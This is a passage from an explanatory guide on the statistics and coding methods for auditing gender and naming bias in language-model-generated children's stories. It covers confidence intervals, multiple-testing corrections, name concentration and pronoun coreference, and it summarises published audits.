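The formula assumes fairly large samples. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) tested it on simulated results and found that its intervals are usually too narrow in small samples. Even with 100 observations, the 95% intervals for a single share contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. When a word appears in none of 50 stories, the formula gives an interval of zero width, as if the word could never appear. For a single share, Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval, which in this case runs from 0 to about 7%.

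To compare two shares, they recommend a Bayesian method that starts by treating every possible share as equally likely and then updates on the data. For "brave", the interval for the difference runs from just above zero to about 0.38, so the choice of method hardly matters here. For Elara, with five of ten stories against two of ten, it runs from roughly −0.1 to 0.6.

### Testing twenty words at once

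Researchers usually check several words, which makes it more likely that at least one will show a significant difference by chance. A p-value is the probability of getting a difference at least as large as the observed one if gender had no effect, and by convention a result below 0.05 counts as significant. If an audit tests twenty unrelated words and gender affects none of them, the probability that at least one looks significant is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

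Holm's correction reduces the risk of any such false alarm to 5%. The researcher sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, then multiplies the smallest by 20, the next by 19, and so on. No adjusted value may be lower than the one before it or higher than 1. Here are the three smallest of twenty invented p-values:

| Word | p-value | Multiplied by | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| gentle | 0.0010 | 20 | 0.020 |
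| clever | 0.0028 | 19 | 0.053 |
| brave | 0.0455 | 18 | 0.819 |

Only "gentle" remains significant. "Brave" would also have been significant if it were the only word tested, but with twenty words, a difference this large would not be surprising by chance. "Brave" may still be more common in one arm, and the researcher could test it again on new stories as a single, planned comparison.

The number of tests has to include every word the researcher looked at. Someone who scans 500 words and reports the 20 largest differences has made 500 comparisons. Grouping words into a few categories beforehand greatly reduces the number of comparisons. Muthukumarana and colleagues tested 12 categories and eight balances between pairs of categories, such as agency against communion, and applied Holm's correction to each set.

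They got their p-values from a permutation test, which needs no formula for the standard error. They shuffled the labels "daughter" and "son" among the stories within each context and recalculated the difference, repeating this 2,000 times. The p-value is the share of shuffles that produce a difference at least as large as the real one, counting the real one as an extra shuffle. The smallest possible p-value is therefore 1/2,001, or about 0.0005. Multiplied by eight, that becomes 0.004, the adjusted p-value they report for the overall balance of agency and communion, so more shuffles might have made it smaller.

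### Many stories from few templates

A researcher can narrow the confidence interval by generating more stories. With 5,000 stories for each prompt, the interval around a difference of 0.20 would run from about 0.18 to 0.22, but it would still apply only to that pair of prompts. Most readers want to know about bedtime stories in general, and stories from the same template are not independent evidence on that question.

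Survey statisticians express this with the design effect, which *GYROval* (2026), a test of cultural values in language models, applies to model evaluations:

design effect = 1 + ρ(n − 1)

Here n is the number of stories per template and ρ is the correlation between stories from the same template. Suppose an audit uses ten templates with 50 stories each to estimate how often heroes are brave, and ρ is 0.1. The design effect is 5.9, so the 500 stories give only as much information as about 85 independent ones. Miller found that accounting for such groups tripled the standard error on one reading test. Treating every answer as independent is an easy mistake to miss because, as *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) points out, it changes only the interval around the estimate.

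A matched comparison removes part of the problem. A template about a dragon produces more brave heroes than one about baking, but it does so for daughters and sons alike, and subtracting one arm from the other cancels this out. What doesn't cancel is any variation in the gender effect itself. In this invented example, the figures are the percentages of stories with a brave hero:

| Template | Daughter | Son | Gap |
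|---|---|---|---|
| Dragon | 50 | 80 | 30 |
| Lost puppy | 40 | 45 | 5 |
| Baking | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| School play | 30 | 25 | −5 |

The average gap is 7.5 points, but it would be zero without the dragon template. Even if each percentage came from a million stories, the 7.5-point average would have a standard error of 7.8 points as an estimate for other templates, which is larger than the average.

To include this variation, the researcher can use a bootstrap that resamples whole contexts. A computer draws contexts at random from the audit, with replacement, until it has as many as the original, so some contexts may appear more than once and others not at all. Each context keeps all its stories from both arms. The computer calculates the average gap, repeats the process thousands of times, and uses the range of the middle 95% of results as the interval. *Evaluating Local Language Model Agents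 for Data Engineering* (2026) used this method on 15 tasks with five attempts each. Its intervals were typically about 1.5 times as wide as intervals that treated every attempt as independent.

Resampling works poorly with only a few contexts. *GYROval* cites about 50 groups as a standard minimum for methods that correct standard errors for grouping, and Bowyer and colleagues found that ordinary bootstrap intervals are too narrow in small samples. A researcher with four templates should report the gap for each one separately.

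Whether this wider interval is necessary depends on the claim. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) distinguish a model's performance on a fixed set of questions from its performance on all similar questions in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a report from NIST, the US standards agency. Some pairs of models differed significantly on the fixed set but not across all similar questions. Likewise, an audit can show clearly that gender matters in its own four templates without showing whether it matters elsewhere.

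Muthukumarana and colleagues resampled whole contexts, which was the right choice for their design, but all their contexts share one wording, so their intervals don't account for how much the result might vary with another template. The researchers also treated the 16 models as fixed, so the intervals don't extend to other models.

### Comparing a prompt with itself

A researcher can also see the effect of chance more directly by comparing two batches of stories from the same prompt. They generate 50 daughter stories, then another 50, and calculate the gap between the batches the same way they calculate the gap between genders. If half of all stories contain "brave", two such batches will differ by at least 10 percentage points about 37% of the time, and by at least 20 points about 6% of the time.

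The same problem affects comparisons between models. *evalci* (2026), a paper on a software library for analysing evaluations, notes that two runs of one model can differ by more than the reported gap between two models. Eloundou and colleagues subtracted reversed stereotypes from stereotypes in their study of ChatGPT for a similar reason.

The results for GPT-4.1 in Muthukumarana and colleagues' audit allow this kind of comparison. They generated five sets of stories from the same prompts, with up to 420 stories per arm in each set, and counted the words in each category:

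| Category | Daughter stories, lowest to highest set | Son stories, lowest to highest set |
|---|---|---|
| Agency | 2,276 to 2,365 | 2,314 to 2,405 |
| Communion | 4,245 to 4,396 | 3,973 to 4,080 |

Every daughter set had more communion words than every son set. The ranges for agency words overlapped, and after adjusting for length, the gender gap changed direction between sets. A researcher who generated only one set could therefore have reported that GPT-4.1 uses more agency words for sons, or fewer, depending on chance.

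Comparing batches generated from the same prompt is especially useful for measures that can't be negative, such as the Jensen–Shannon divergence that Ouyang and colleagues used to compare adjectives. Chance can raise or lower an ordinary difference, but it always pushes a divergence above zero, because even two batches of daughter stories will never contain exactly the same adjectives. A divergence of 0.08 between daughter and son stories therefore means little until the researcher knows whether the divergence between two daughter batches is 0.02 or 0.07. The batches should be the same size as the daughter and son samples, since smaller samples produce larger divergences.

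### Comparing the spread

An audit that reports only averages can miss differences between the two arms. Suppose every daughter story contains five agency words, while half of the son stories contain none and the other half contain ten. Both arms average five, but sons get either a timid or a daring hero, while daughters always get a moderate one.

Researchers usually measure spread with the standard deviation, and they can test a difference between two standard deviations with the same shuffling method they use for averages. Other features need other measures, such as the number of different settings or how often a model reuses one name. Kaplan compared spread in recommendation letters and found that Mary's varied more than James's.

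Estimates of spread are less reliable than they look. If the counts roughly follow a bell curve, then with 50 stories per arm, one standard deviation has to be about a third larger than the other before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. Rates per thousand words also vary more in shorter stories, because one extra counted word changes the rate by ten in a 100-word story but only five in a 200-word story. If stories for daughters are shorter, their rates will vary more even if the model writes the same way for sons and daughters.

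### How many stories are enough?

The number of stories needed depends on the smallest difference the researcher wants to detect, and it quadruples each time that difference is halved. A common goal is an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level. For one pair of prompts and a word that appears in about half of the stories, this takes about 100 stories from each prompt to detect a gap of 20 percentage points, 400 for a gap of 10 points, and 1,600 for a gap of 5 points.

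By this standard, the 50 stories per arm in the "brave" example were too few. A true gap of 20 points would reach significance only about half the time. A true gap of 10 points could reach significance only if chance nearly doubled it, so a significant result would exaggerate the gap.

For an audit with many contexts, Miller gives a formula for comparing two models on the same questions, which also works for two arms in the same contexts. The number of contexts needed is

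n = 7.85 × (ω² + σ₁²/K + σ₂²/K) / δ²

where δ is the gap to detect, ω² is the variance of the true gender gap between contexts, σ₁² and σ₂² are the variances among stories from the same prompt in each arm, and K is the number of stories per prompt. The number 7.85 comes from the 80% and 5% targets. Suppose that the researcher wants to detect an average gap of 10 points, that the true gap varies between contexts with a standard deviation of 15 points, and that the word appears in about half of the stories. Then δ is 0.10, ω² is 0.0225 and each σ² is 0.25.

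| Stories per prompt | Contexts needed | Stories in total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 411 | 822 |
| 5 | 97 | 970 |
| 10 | 57 | 1,140 |
| 50 | 26 | 2,600 |

Adding contexts is more efficient than adding stories to the same contexts. With 17 contexts or fewer, this audit would miss its target no matter how many stories the model wrote. One story per prompt needs the fewest stories overall, but the researcher then can't see how much stories from the same prompt vary, so it is worth generating a few for each. The variances are guesses until somebody measures them. A small trial run can supply rough values and reveal broken prompts, and the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends starting with one.

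## Coding character names

Names are the easiest part of a story to turn into data. Suppose a story from a daughter arm is about a girl called Élara Voss. The other characters are her brother Mateo, a talking fox called Ember and an old lighthouse keeper who isn't named. To code the names, the researcher lists the named characters, picks out the protagonist, reduces each name to a standard form and checks whether parents usually give it to girls or to boys.

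### Finding the names and the protagonist

Most researchers now use a language model to list the characters' names. In *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) had a small OpenAI model extract the first names of all human or human-like characters. Their instructions excluded surnames, titles and unnamed characters, so the model should omit the old keeper in the example. It would probably include Ember, although it's debatable whether a talking fox is human-like. The model had to copy each name exactly from the story, and the researchers then checked that the name appeared there. This check catches names the model made up but not names it missed.

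Finding the missed names requires a sample of stories labelled by hand. In *Laissez-Faire Harms*, Shieh, Vassel and colleagues (2024) analysed 500,000 short texts from five 2023 chatbots, extracting names with a version of GPT-3.5 they had fine-tuned on 150 labelled examples. In a test on 4,600 texts, 98.1% of the names the model extracted were correct, and it found 99.3% of the names in the texts.

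Many characters have no name. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde, 2026) extracted 88,919 characters and excluded 27,554 that were unnamed or had only a role, such as "the detective", and another 3,487 whose name was a word from the prompt, such as Phoenix. Llama 3.3 70B used proper names in only 12% of its stories. An audit should report the share of nameless characters in each arm, because if a model writes "Oliver" in one arm and "the little girl" in the other, that difference won't appear in a list of names.

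The protagonist is usually the character the story mentions most often, counting pronouns as well as names. Finding this character requires coreference resolution, working out which character each pronoun or noun refers to. Taking the first name that appears is simpler, but a bedtime story may begin "Close your eyes, Lily" and then be about a fox. Muthukumarana and colleagues made the protagonist easier to identify by requesting stories with one main character.

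Using only the protagonist's name also gives one name per story, which avoids treating names in the same story as independent. In *The Ghost Couple*, Brzozowski and Chung (2026) asked nine versions of Claude 30 times each for fictional pairs, such as two research partners. With Claude Opus 4, Elena Vasquez appeared in 37% of the answers and Marcus Chen in 27%. They appeared together in 20%, compared with the roughly 10% expected if the names were independent. Thirty answers per version give only rough figures, though most of the other versions showed the same tendency. Repeating one such couple is enough to produce an even split of women and men.

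### Putting names into a standard form

Mozo Quesada and colleagues reduced names to the first given name, in lower case and without accents, so Élara Voss became "elara". In a few cases, their program still confused María with Mara.

The standard form of a name has to match the list the researcher will use to look up gender. The Social Security Administration's *Background information for popular names* explains that the American records omit hyphens and spaces, so Julie-Anne appears as Julieanne. Caitlin, Kaitlyn and five other spellings each have their own entry.

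The full name is also worth keeping. *Inferring Gender from Names on the Web* (2016) points out that a surname can help with an ambiguous first name, because it suggests which culture the name comes from. For example, Andrea Rossi is probably a man and Andrea Schmidt probably a woman.

### Looking up gender

A common rule is to assign a gender to a name if at least 95% of the people with that name in American records are the same gender. *The role of gender in scholarly authorship* (2012) applied this rule to 2.8 million authorships of academic papers, using the 1,000 most popular boys' and girls' names of each year. The researchers could assign a gender to 73.3%. Another 24.3% had a name that wasn't on the list, and only 2.4% had a name that both sexes use.

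A list of the top 1,000 names also misses more girls than boys. According to the Social Security Administration's *Beyond the Top 1000 Names*, the list covers 75.6% of the boys born in 2025 but only 67.3% of the girls, because parents choose girls' names from a wider range. If a model wrote about equal numbers of girls and boys and used names as often as those parents did, about 53% of the characters whose names were on the list would be male. The agency also publishes a nearly complete file of names, which avoids most of this error.

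Even a complete file doesn't help with invented names, which language models use often. Mozo Quesada and colleagues compared the characters in their English stories with American records from 1880 to 2008, and on average only 52.2% had a name that appeared there. Elara is a real name, but VICE's *This Is the Perfect Baby Name According to AI* reports that the naming expert Laura Wattenberg calls it "extremely rare" among people, and the Government of British Columbia's *ELARA* page lists eight girls for 2025. If one arm has more invented names than the other, leaving them out distorts the comparison.

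Unisex names cause a different problem. In the American records from 1880 to 2018, 10,773 of 98,400 names belonged to both boys and girls, according to *Gender Classification of Names with Character Based Machine Learning Models* (2021). Some of these are probably clerical errors, since the agency warns that the recorded sex may be wrong, but others, such as Micah, are common to both. A researcher can count a name as 0.6 of a female character if 60% of the people with that name are female. This gives a reasonable total across many stories, though it can't determine the gender of any one character.

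An American list is not enough for stories set in many countries. The method in *Evolution of Cybersecurity Subdisciplines* (2025) combines several sources of name statistics and gives more weight to those that usually agree with the others. It labels a name only if the remaining uncertainty is below a chosen limit. A worldwide consensus can still be wrong about a particular story, and *The Legibility Gap* (2026) warns that all such tools can make mistakes with names that cross cultural boundaries.

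Another option is to ask a language model, which can classify Elara and perhaps even Zorvath. Its answer reflects how texts use the name, which may differ from how parents use it. *Science under Threat?* (2026) had an open OpenAI model choose between "male", "mostly male", "mostly female", "female" and "impossible to know", and treated the last answer as missing. In *Beyond Binary Gender Labels* (2024), most models classified over 80% of male and female names correctly but under 40% of gender-neutral ones, and they did better with English names than with others. Newer models may have improved, but a researcher should still check a sample by hand.

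A story usually calls the character "she" or "he", which makes it unnecessary to look up the name's gender. Shieh and colleagues took gender from pronouns, titles and words such as "mother", and used names only to estimate race. The lookup is then needed only for characters without any such word, but it can also reveal errors. If the pronoun is "he" and the name is Elara, either the program has mixed up two characters or the story is about a boy called Elara.

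### Measuring how often names repeat

Name concentration measures how much a model reuses the same names. It is the chance that two different characters, drawn at random from the sample, share a name:

name concentration = Σ c(c − 1) / (N(N − 1))

N is the number of named characters and c is the number who have a particular name. The first character drawn has that name with probability c/N. That leaves c − 1 characters with the same name among the remaining N − 1, so the second character drawn matches the first with probability (c − 1)/(N − 1). Multiplying the two probabilities and adding up the products for all names gives the formula. Its value is 0 if every name is different and 1 if all the characters have the same name.

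Suppose that an audit codes the protagonists of 20 stories in each arm. In the daughter arm, eight are called Elara, four are called Mara and the other eight all have different names:

(8 × 7 + 4 × 3) / (20 × 19) = 68/380 ≈ 0.179

In the son arm, six are called Elias and the other 14 all have different names:

(6 × 5) / (20 × 19) = 30/380 ≈ 0.079

A name that occurs once adds nothing to the concentration, because c − 1 is zero. A model that picked evenly from k names would have a concentration of about 1/k. The daughter arm therefore repeats names about as often as if the model picked evenly from five or six names, and the son arm as if it picked evenly from about thirteen.

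This difference of 0.100 has a standard error of about 0.085, so with so few stories it could easily be due to chance. Shuffling the daughter and son labels would be the wrong test, because it would put Elara and Elias in the same arm and make both arms look more varied than they are. Generating a second batch of stories for each arm is a better check.

The result also depends on what counts as the same name. Voss, in *AI Names* (2026), asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 for the name of a character in a novel, 100 times for each type of character. The concentrations below are calculated from the published counts:

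| Character | Most common first name | Concentration, first names | Concentration, full names |
|---|---|---|---|
| A woman living in York | Eleanor (100) | 1.00 | 0.29 |
| A man living in York | Thomas (99) | 0.98 | 0.16 |
| The protagonist's wife | Eleanor (80) | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| The protagonist's husband | Marcus (34) | 0.21 | 0.15 |

For the two people in York, there is almost no gender difference in first names, but the women's full names are nearly twice as concentrated as the men's. A researcher who tried both counts could choose whether to report a gap, so the counting rule has to be set before looking at the data. Wives' names are much less varied than husbands' by either count, but two pairs of requests are too few to tell whether this holds more widely.

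### Elias, Mara and Elara

Hamilton and Mimno show how strong these habits are when a prompt specifies nothing about the story. They collected 20,000 stories by sending five versions of "Write a story" to four models, 1,000 times each. "Elias" appeared in 26.5% of the stories, "Mara" in 16.7% and "Elara" in 13.1%. At least one of 11 words, including these three names, "lighthouse" and "clockmaker", appeared in 88.3% of the stories.

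The overall percentages hide the fact that each name belongs mostly to one model. These are the uses per million words:

| Model | Elias | Mara | Elara |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 9 | 48 | 3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 10,752 | 0.5 | 153 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 899 | 10,718 | 110 |
| OLMo 7B Think | 893 | 85 | 6,626 |

Gemini uses a man's name most often, while GPT and OLMo each use a woman's name most often. A count of male and female protagonists could therefore give opposite results for Gemini and GPT mainly because their most common names differ.

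Hamilton and Mimno looked for the source of these words. "Elias" was about 900 times as frequent in the generated stories as in a collection of 2,700 recent novels, so the models weren't copying the habits of published authors. They then searched OLMo 3's training data, which the Allen Institute for AI has made public. The names were rare in the web pages first used to train the model to predict text. They were more common in the post-training data, which later shaped how the model answers users, but even there only 3,053 of 78,958 stories contained any of the 11 words. The share rose from 3.0% in the stage where the model learns to imitate sample answers to 8.0% in the stage where it learns which of two answers is preferred, and to 10.9% in the final stage of reinforcement learning.

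A small number of stories thus seems to have had a very large influence, but Hamilton and Mimno didn't test this directly by retraining the model without them. Some of the 3,053 stories contain only a word like "baker" or "mayor" and none of the three names. The other three companies don't publish their training data, so the explanation may not apply to their models.

Still, the finding could explain a repeated name without any belief about gender. Suppose a model writes 100 stories from an open prompt, and 60 have a heroine, 45 of them called Elara. Without the Elaras, only 15 of the remaining 55 protagonists are female. Most of the 100 stories do have a heroine, but that majority depends on one name, which a new version of the model may stop using. When Brzozowski and Chung asked for a single fictional expert, the name Elena Vasquez appeared in 66% of Claude Sonnet 4's answers and 6% of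 Claude Sonnet 4.6's. An audit should therefore report the gender split with and without the most common name.

### Banning the favourite names

Mozo Quesada and colleagues tested several ways to stop models from overusing a few names, including forbidding those names. The 20 models they tested wrote 44,782 stories in English, Spanish, French and German. Most of the prompts gave five pictures or words that the story had to include in order. Without any remedy, a typical model gave its most common name to about 21% of its characters.

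The researchers then gave each model a list of its own 20 most frequent names and told it not to use them. They split the concentration into a part from names that were already common and a part from new ones. The part from already common names fell from 0.070 to 0.002, while the part from new names rose from 0.002 to 0.014. Gemma 3 27B's usual name changed from Tiber to Hemlock, and Ministral 3 14B's changed from Elias to Veyra. Mozo Quesada and colleagues call this the balloon effect, since squeezing a balloon in one place makes it bulge in another. They conclude that lists of banned names don't remove the problem, which is a little harsh, because total concentration still fell by more than three quarters on average.

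One model, Llama 3.3 70B, got worse. It had rarely named its characters, but when given a list of forbidden names, it called 78 of them Zorvath and 73 Zephyrine, and the concentration of its names rose from 0.028 to 0.081.

Across the 20 models, the ban also reduced the share of English characters whose names appear in the American records from 52.2% to 20.2%. The ban is therefore a poor choice for a gender audit, because the audit would lose most of its name lookups and would test a prompt that few parents write. A vaguer instruction to avoid clichéd names had no significant effect on concentration.

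A more elaborate method worked much better. The model wrote the story with blanks for the names and then proposed five sets of names, and a program rejected any set containing a name already common in the model's earlier stories. This cut the average concentration from 0.073 to 0.004, with little loss of real names. The method is useful for generating varied stories, but an audit of ordinary use has to measure the names a model chooses without intervention.

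The most common names also differ between languages. Elara was the most common name in the English stories, at 18.0% of characters, and Leo was the most common in French, at 16.6%. Researchers who audit stories in both languages should compute the gap between girls' and boys' names separately for each language. Otherwise, a difference in the mix of languages could be mistaken for a gender difference.

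### From names to stereotypes

Besides gender and variety, names suggest a character's age and background. American records list the number of babies given each name every year, so a researcher can work out when most people called Eleanor were born. For ethnicity, Shieh and colleagues used Florida voter records, in which people state their own race. They divided each name among racial and ethnic groups according to these records, so Maria counts as 72.3% Latino and Sarah as 74.9% White. Surnames can suggest background just as strongly. Claude Sonnet 4.5 named all 100 of Voss's software developers Marcus Chen, while many of the plumbers had Italian or Polish surnames, such as Castellano and Kowalski.

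None of this shows whether a model treats girls and boys in a stereotyped way. A character named Elara can steer the ship in one story and wait for someone to rescue her in another. Evidence of how the model treats her has to come from the rest of the text, for example from her role or from the word rates that Muthukumarana and colleagues measured.

Shieh and colleagues counted names by role. In some of their prompts, a star student helps a struggling one. Maria was the struggling student 13,580 times and the star 364 times, whereas Sarah was the struggling student 5,939 times and the star 10,925 times. Both are women's names, so the contrast is in ethnicity. A simple count of names would have hidden this contrast, and would even have made the stories look diverse because Maria appeared thousands of times.

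A model that keeps reusing one name can also distort this kind of result. Amari, a name that counts as 86.4% Black, was the star student 1,251 times and the struggling student only twice. All of those star students came from one model, Google's PaLM 2, so the counts don't show a general exception to the pattern for minority names.

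## Coding pronouns when the prompt leaves gender open

The prompt "Tell me a story about a bear" leaves the bear's gender open. A researcher can send a prompt like this many times and count how often the model makes the main character female, male or neither.

An audit needs open prompts as well as matched ones, because results from one may not hold for the other. Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026), in *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, had four versions of OLMo 3 write short narratives about people in 15 jobs, with and without the person's gender in the prompt. The versions were the base model, which had only learned to predict text, and the model after each of three stages of post-training. When the prompt gave the gender, narratives about men were more varied in content after every stage than in the base model, by 0.69 to 0.99 standard deviations. Narratives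 about women were 0.27 standard deviations more varied after the first stage and not significantly more varied after the other two. When the model chose the gender, post-training affected narratives about women and men about equally.

### Linking each pronoun to a character

Pronouns usually reveal which gender the model chose, but most stories have several characters, so coding the pronouns requires coreference resolution. In an example from *Neutrality Bites*, a bear and a farmer see a jar of honey in a store, and the next sentence is "The farmer asked her if she wanted it."

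- "Her" can't be the farmer, because English would then use "herself". It must be the bear.
- "She" could be either of them. The bear is more likely, since people usually ask others what those others want.
- "It" could be the honey or the bear. The story has just called the bear "her", so "it" is probably the honey.

The words that refer to the bear are therefore "the bear", "her" and "she", so the researcher codes the bear as female. The sentence doesn't give the farmer's gender. If it were instead "The farmer asked the bear if she could open it", "she" could refer to either of them, and the researcher should leave the bear's gender uncoded unless a later sentence makes it clear.

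*Neutrality Bites* used a program called FastCoref and compared its results with the researchers' own labels for 200 randomly chosen stories. The mean F1 score was 0.95, on a scale from 0 to 1 that combines the share of the program's labels that are right with the share of real cases it finds. The researchers also read the stories that the program had labelled as neutral or as having no pronoun. The check is weakest for female characters, because only about 2% of the stories had a female lead and a random sample of 200 would contain four or five of them. Checking extra stories from this category would solve the problem.

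Coreference errors can also favour one gender. *Ellipsis Resolution as Question Answering* (2019) tested a coreference model on a standard collection of texts, and the model matched "he" and "his" to the right person about 20% more often than "she" and "her". Female pronouns were half as common as male ones in that collection, which probably explains the difference. Suppose a program links 90% of the pronouns for male leads and 75% of those for female leads. If a model writes 50 stories about each, the audit will count 45 men and about 37 women, and an even split will look 55% male. Newer programs may do better, but the researcher should report accuracy separately for each gender.

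In some simple stories, counting pronouns is enough to identify the protagonist's. Spillner (2024), in *Unexpected Gender Stereotypes in AI-generated Stories*, counted "she", "he" and "they" in ChatGPT's stories about people at work and took the most frequent one as the protagonist's pronoun. Nearly all the stories had a single named character, and the count agreed with a human reading in all 90 stories that Spillner checked. This method would often fail in a story with two characters, such as a bear and a farmer.

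### Stories with "I", "they", "it" or no pronoun

A first-person narrator is "I", so pronouns may not show the narrator's gender. Chen, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *More Women, Same Stereotypes*, avoided the problem by requesting the main character's full name and looking up its gender. In Gadhia and colleagues' study, 15.9% of the narratives written from prompts that stated a gender were in the first person and had no gendered pronouns. The researchers therefore had a small language model, Flan-T5-XL, read each narrative and label it "male", "female" or "none" using any available clue, such as a name or title.

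They tested this method on the narratives whose prompts had stated the gender, where they knew the right answer. The method labelled 90.5% of these correctly, 4.0% as "none" and 5.5% as the opposite gender. Auditors who include matched prompts about the protagonist can run the same check without labelling stories by hand.

"They" is harder to code because it can mean one person or several. It was the most frequent pronoun in 31 of Spillner's stories, and in 29 of these it referred to the protagonist and a colleague. Only the other two had a protagonist who was non-binary or of unspecified gender, and both protagonists were computer programmers. *Harms of Gender Exclusivity and Challenges in Non-Binary Representation in Language Technologies* (2021) warns that software may mistake a person called "they" for several people, and a person called "it" for an object.

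*Toward Gender-Inclusive Coreference Resolution* (Cao and Daumé, 2019) tested how well programs handle pronouns in texts that included encyclopedia articles about non-binary people and fan fiction. The programs recognised at least 95% of "he" and "she" pronouns as referring to someone, about 90% of "they" pronouns, and about 13% of newer pronouns such as "xe". Linking "they" to the right person is harder than recognising that it refers to someone. *Gender-Inclusive Grammatical Error Correction through Augmentation* (2023) cites an experiment in which every program did worse when "they" meant one person than when it meant several. If an audit finds no non-binary characters, someone should read a sample of the "they" stories before reporting that there are none.

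The true number is probably small, though. Shieh and colleagues tested five chatbots, and less than 0.5% of characters had non-binary pronouns in every model except GPT-3.5, where the share reached 3.9% in stories about learning.

The pronoun "it" is ordinary English for a pig but an insult for a plumber. Auditors should record "it", "they" and the absence of any pronoun as three separate outcomes, since only "they" can suggest a non-binary character. Auditors can always combine the outcomes later.

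### Stories about people at work

Spillner's results are now mostly of historical interest, because they come from GPT-3.5. Spillner asked the model for a story about a day in the life of someone with a given job. People in an earlier survey had rated half of the 66 jobs as typically male and half as typically female, so the model should have written about as many men as women whether it copied the stereotypes or ignored them. Spillner generated 2,102 stories but used only 27 per job for the overall figure, so that every job counted equally. The protagonist was female in 66% of the stories used.

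Nearly all the typically female jobs had only female protagonists. Some typically male jobs, such as butcher, carpenter and computer programmer, stayed male. Pilots, professors and chefs were about evenly split. Doctors, lawyers, astronauts and research scientists were at least 80% female, with doctors at 97%.

The overall figure of 66% is therefore an average of jobs that were almost all female and others that were almost all male. *Generating the Modal Worker* (van der Linden, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) found the same tendency in over 1.5 million short worker profiles from four newer models. The models had to fill in a field for gender, so nobody needed to code pronouns. The models mostly gave each of the 41 occupations one dominant gender, whereas real occupations are more mixed.

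Chen and colleagues covered more jobs and models, with 106 occupations and ten models from OpenAI, Google and Meta in the latest version of their paper. Each model wrote the opening of a story about a person in each occupation in 75 separate sessions, for a total of 7,950 openings per model. Women were typically between 65% and a little over 80% of the main characters. At least 80% of the characters were women in 35 occupations, while at least 80% were men in only five.

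The models still ranked the occupations much as people do. For example, if people think of nurses as 90% female, doctors as 40% and carpenters as 5%, and a model's stories make them 100%, 85% and 30% female, the model's percentages are all higher but the order is the same. Chen and colleagues compared rankings using Kendall's tau, which is the share of occupation pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Identical rankings score 1 and unrelated ones about 0.

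For GPT-4o, tau was 0.57 with human ratings of how male or female each job seems, and 0.54 with the actual shares of men and women in the US workforce. The other nine models were also closer to the ratings. Chen and colleagues conclude that the models follow stereotypes more than reality, but the differences are modest and may partly come from the data. For example, people rated writers and authors separately, while the workforce statistics combine them. Combining jobs this way would lower the match with the workforce even if the models reflected it accurately.

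### Doctors, surgeons and nurses

Menz, Kuderer and colleagues (2024), in *Gender Representation of Health Care Professionals in Large Language Model–Generated Stories*, studied only three jobs but varied the prompt much more. They combined ten ways of requesting a 100-word story with ten instructions about how to begin it, and sent each of the 100 prompts five times. Three language models then extracted the pronouns. The researchers settled any disagreements themselves and confirmed the result in all of 1,000 randomly chosen stories. The percentages show how often the character was "she":

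| | Doctors | Surgeons | Nurses |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 50 | 36 | 100 |
| GPT-4 | 84 | 80 | 98 |
| Gemini Pro | 68 | 64 | 100 |
| Llama 2 70B | 79 | 59 | 100 |
| US workforce | 39 | 18 | 88 |

All four models made the share of women in all three jobs higher than it is in the workforce. But GPT-3.5 made half of its doctors female in this study, compared with 97% in Spillner's. The two studies used different versions of GPT-3.5, and Spillner also told the model that it was a short-story writer. Either difference could explain the gap, so neither figure describes GPT-3.5 in general.

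Menz and colleagues then sent another 43,200 prompts with one extra word, such as "humble", "arrogant", "junior" or "senior", before the job title. "Impolite", "unempathetic" and "arrogant" reduced the female share of doctors and surgeons to below 12% in every model. GPT-4, which had made 84% of its doctors female, made nearly all the arrogant ones male. "Uninquisitive" and "unimaginative" had almost as strong an effect. Words for seniority also reduced the female share of doctors in the three models other than GPT-4. No group of words significantly changed the female share of nurses, which remained at least 92%.

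When the prompt gave a doctor an unpleasant trait, the doctor was usually a man. An audit that used only the plain prompt would have found mostly women and missed this pattern.

### Talking animals

*Neutrality Bites* gave six models the start of a story in which an animal says it must go somewhere, such as a river or a farm, and asked them for up to three more sentences. The prompts covered seven animals and four settings, and most models ran at three temperatures, which produced 23,800 stories. The main character was male in 40.6% of the stories and female in 2.2%. Nearly all the rest used "it" or only a noun such as "the bear".

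The comparison with human writers comes from an earlier survey of 1,327 people by *The Pudding*, a data journalism outlet. Of the respondents' stories, 39.9% had a male animal and 13.4% had a female one.

The last column of the table leaves out neutral characters and is calculated from the published percentages:

| | Neutral or no pronoun (%) | Male (%) | Female (%) | Female share of gendered animals (%) |
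|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 | 85.3 | 11.5 | 3.2 | 22 |
| Mistral Medium | 71.9 | 27.9 | 0.2 | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62.0 | 34.3 | 3.8 | 10 |
| GPT-4o | 57.0 | 40.2 | 2.8 | 7 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 35.6 | 62.7 | 1.7 | 3 |
| GPT-5.1 | 33.0 | 65.2 | 1.8 | 3 |
| People | 46.7 | 39.8 | 13.4 | 25 |

The researchers calculate that the models were six times less likely than people to write a female animal. That figure is a little too high because the survey used only the river setting, while the models' total covers all four settings. In the models' river stories, 2.8% of the animals were female and 31.6% were male, so the models were about five times less likely than people to write a female animal and somewhat less likely to write a male one. The respondents were readers of one website who chose to take part, so they may not be typical. None of this changes the main result. Female bears, for instance,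 appeared in 8 of 3,400 stories.

According to the University of Washington (2026), where the researchers work, about 3% of the people's answers used "they" for the animal. The models used "they" for a single animal only twice in 23,800 stories.

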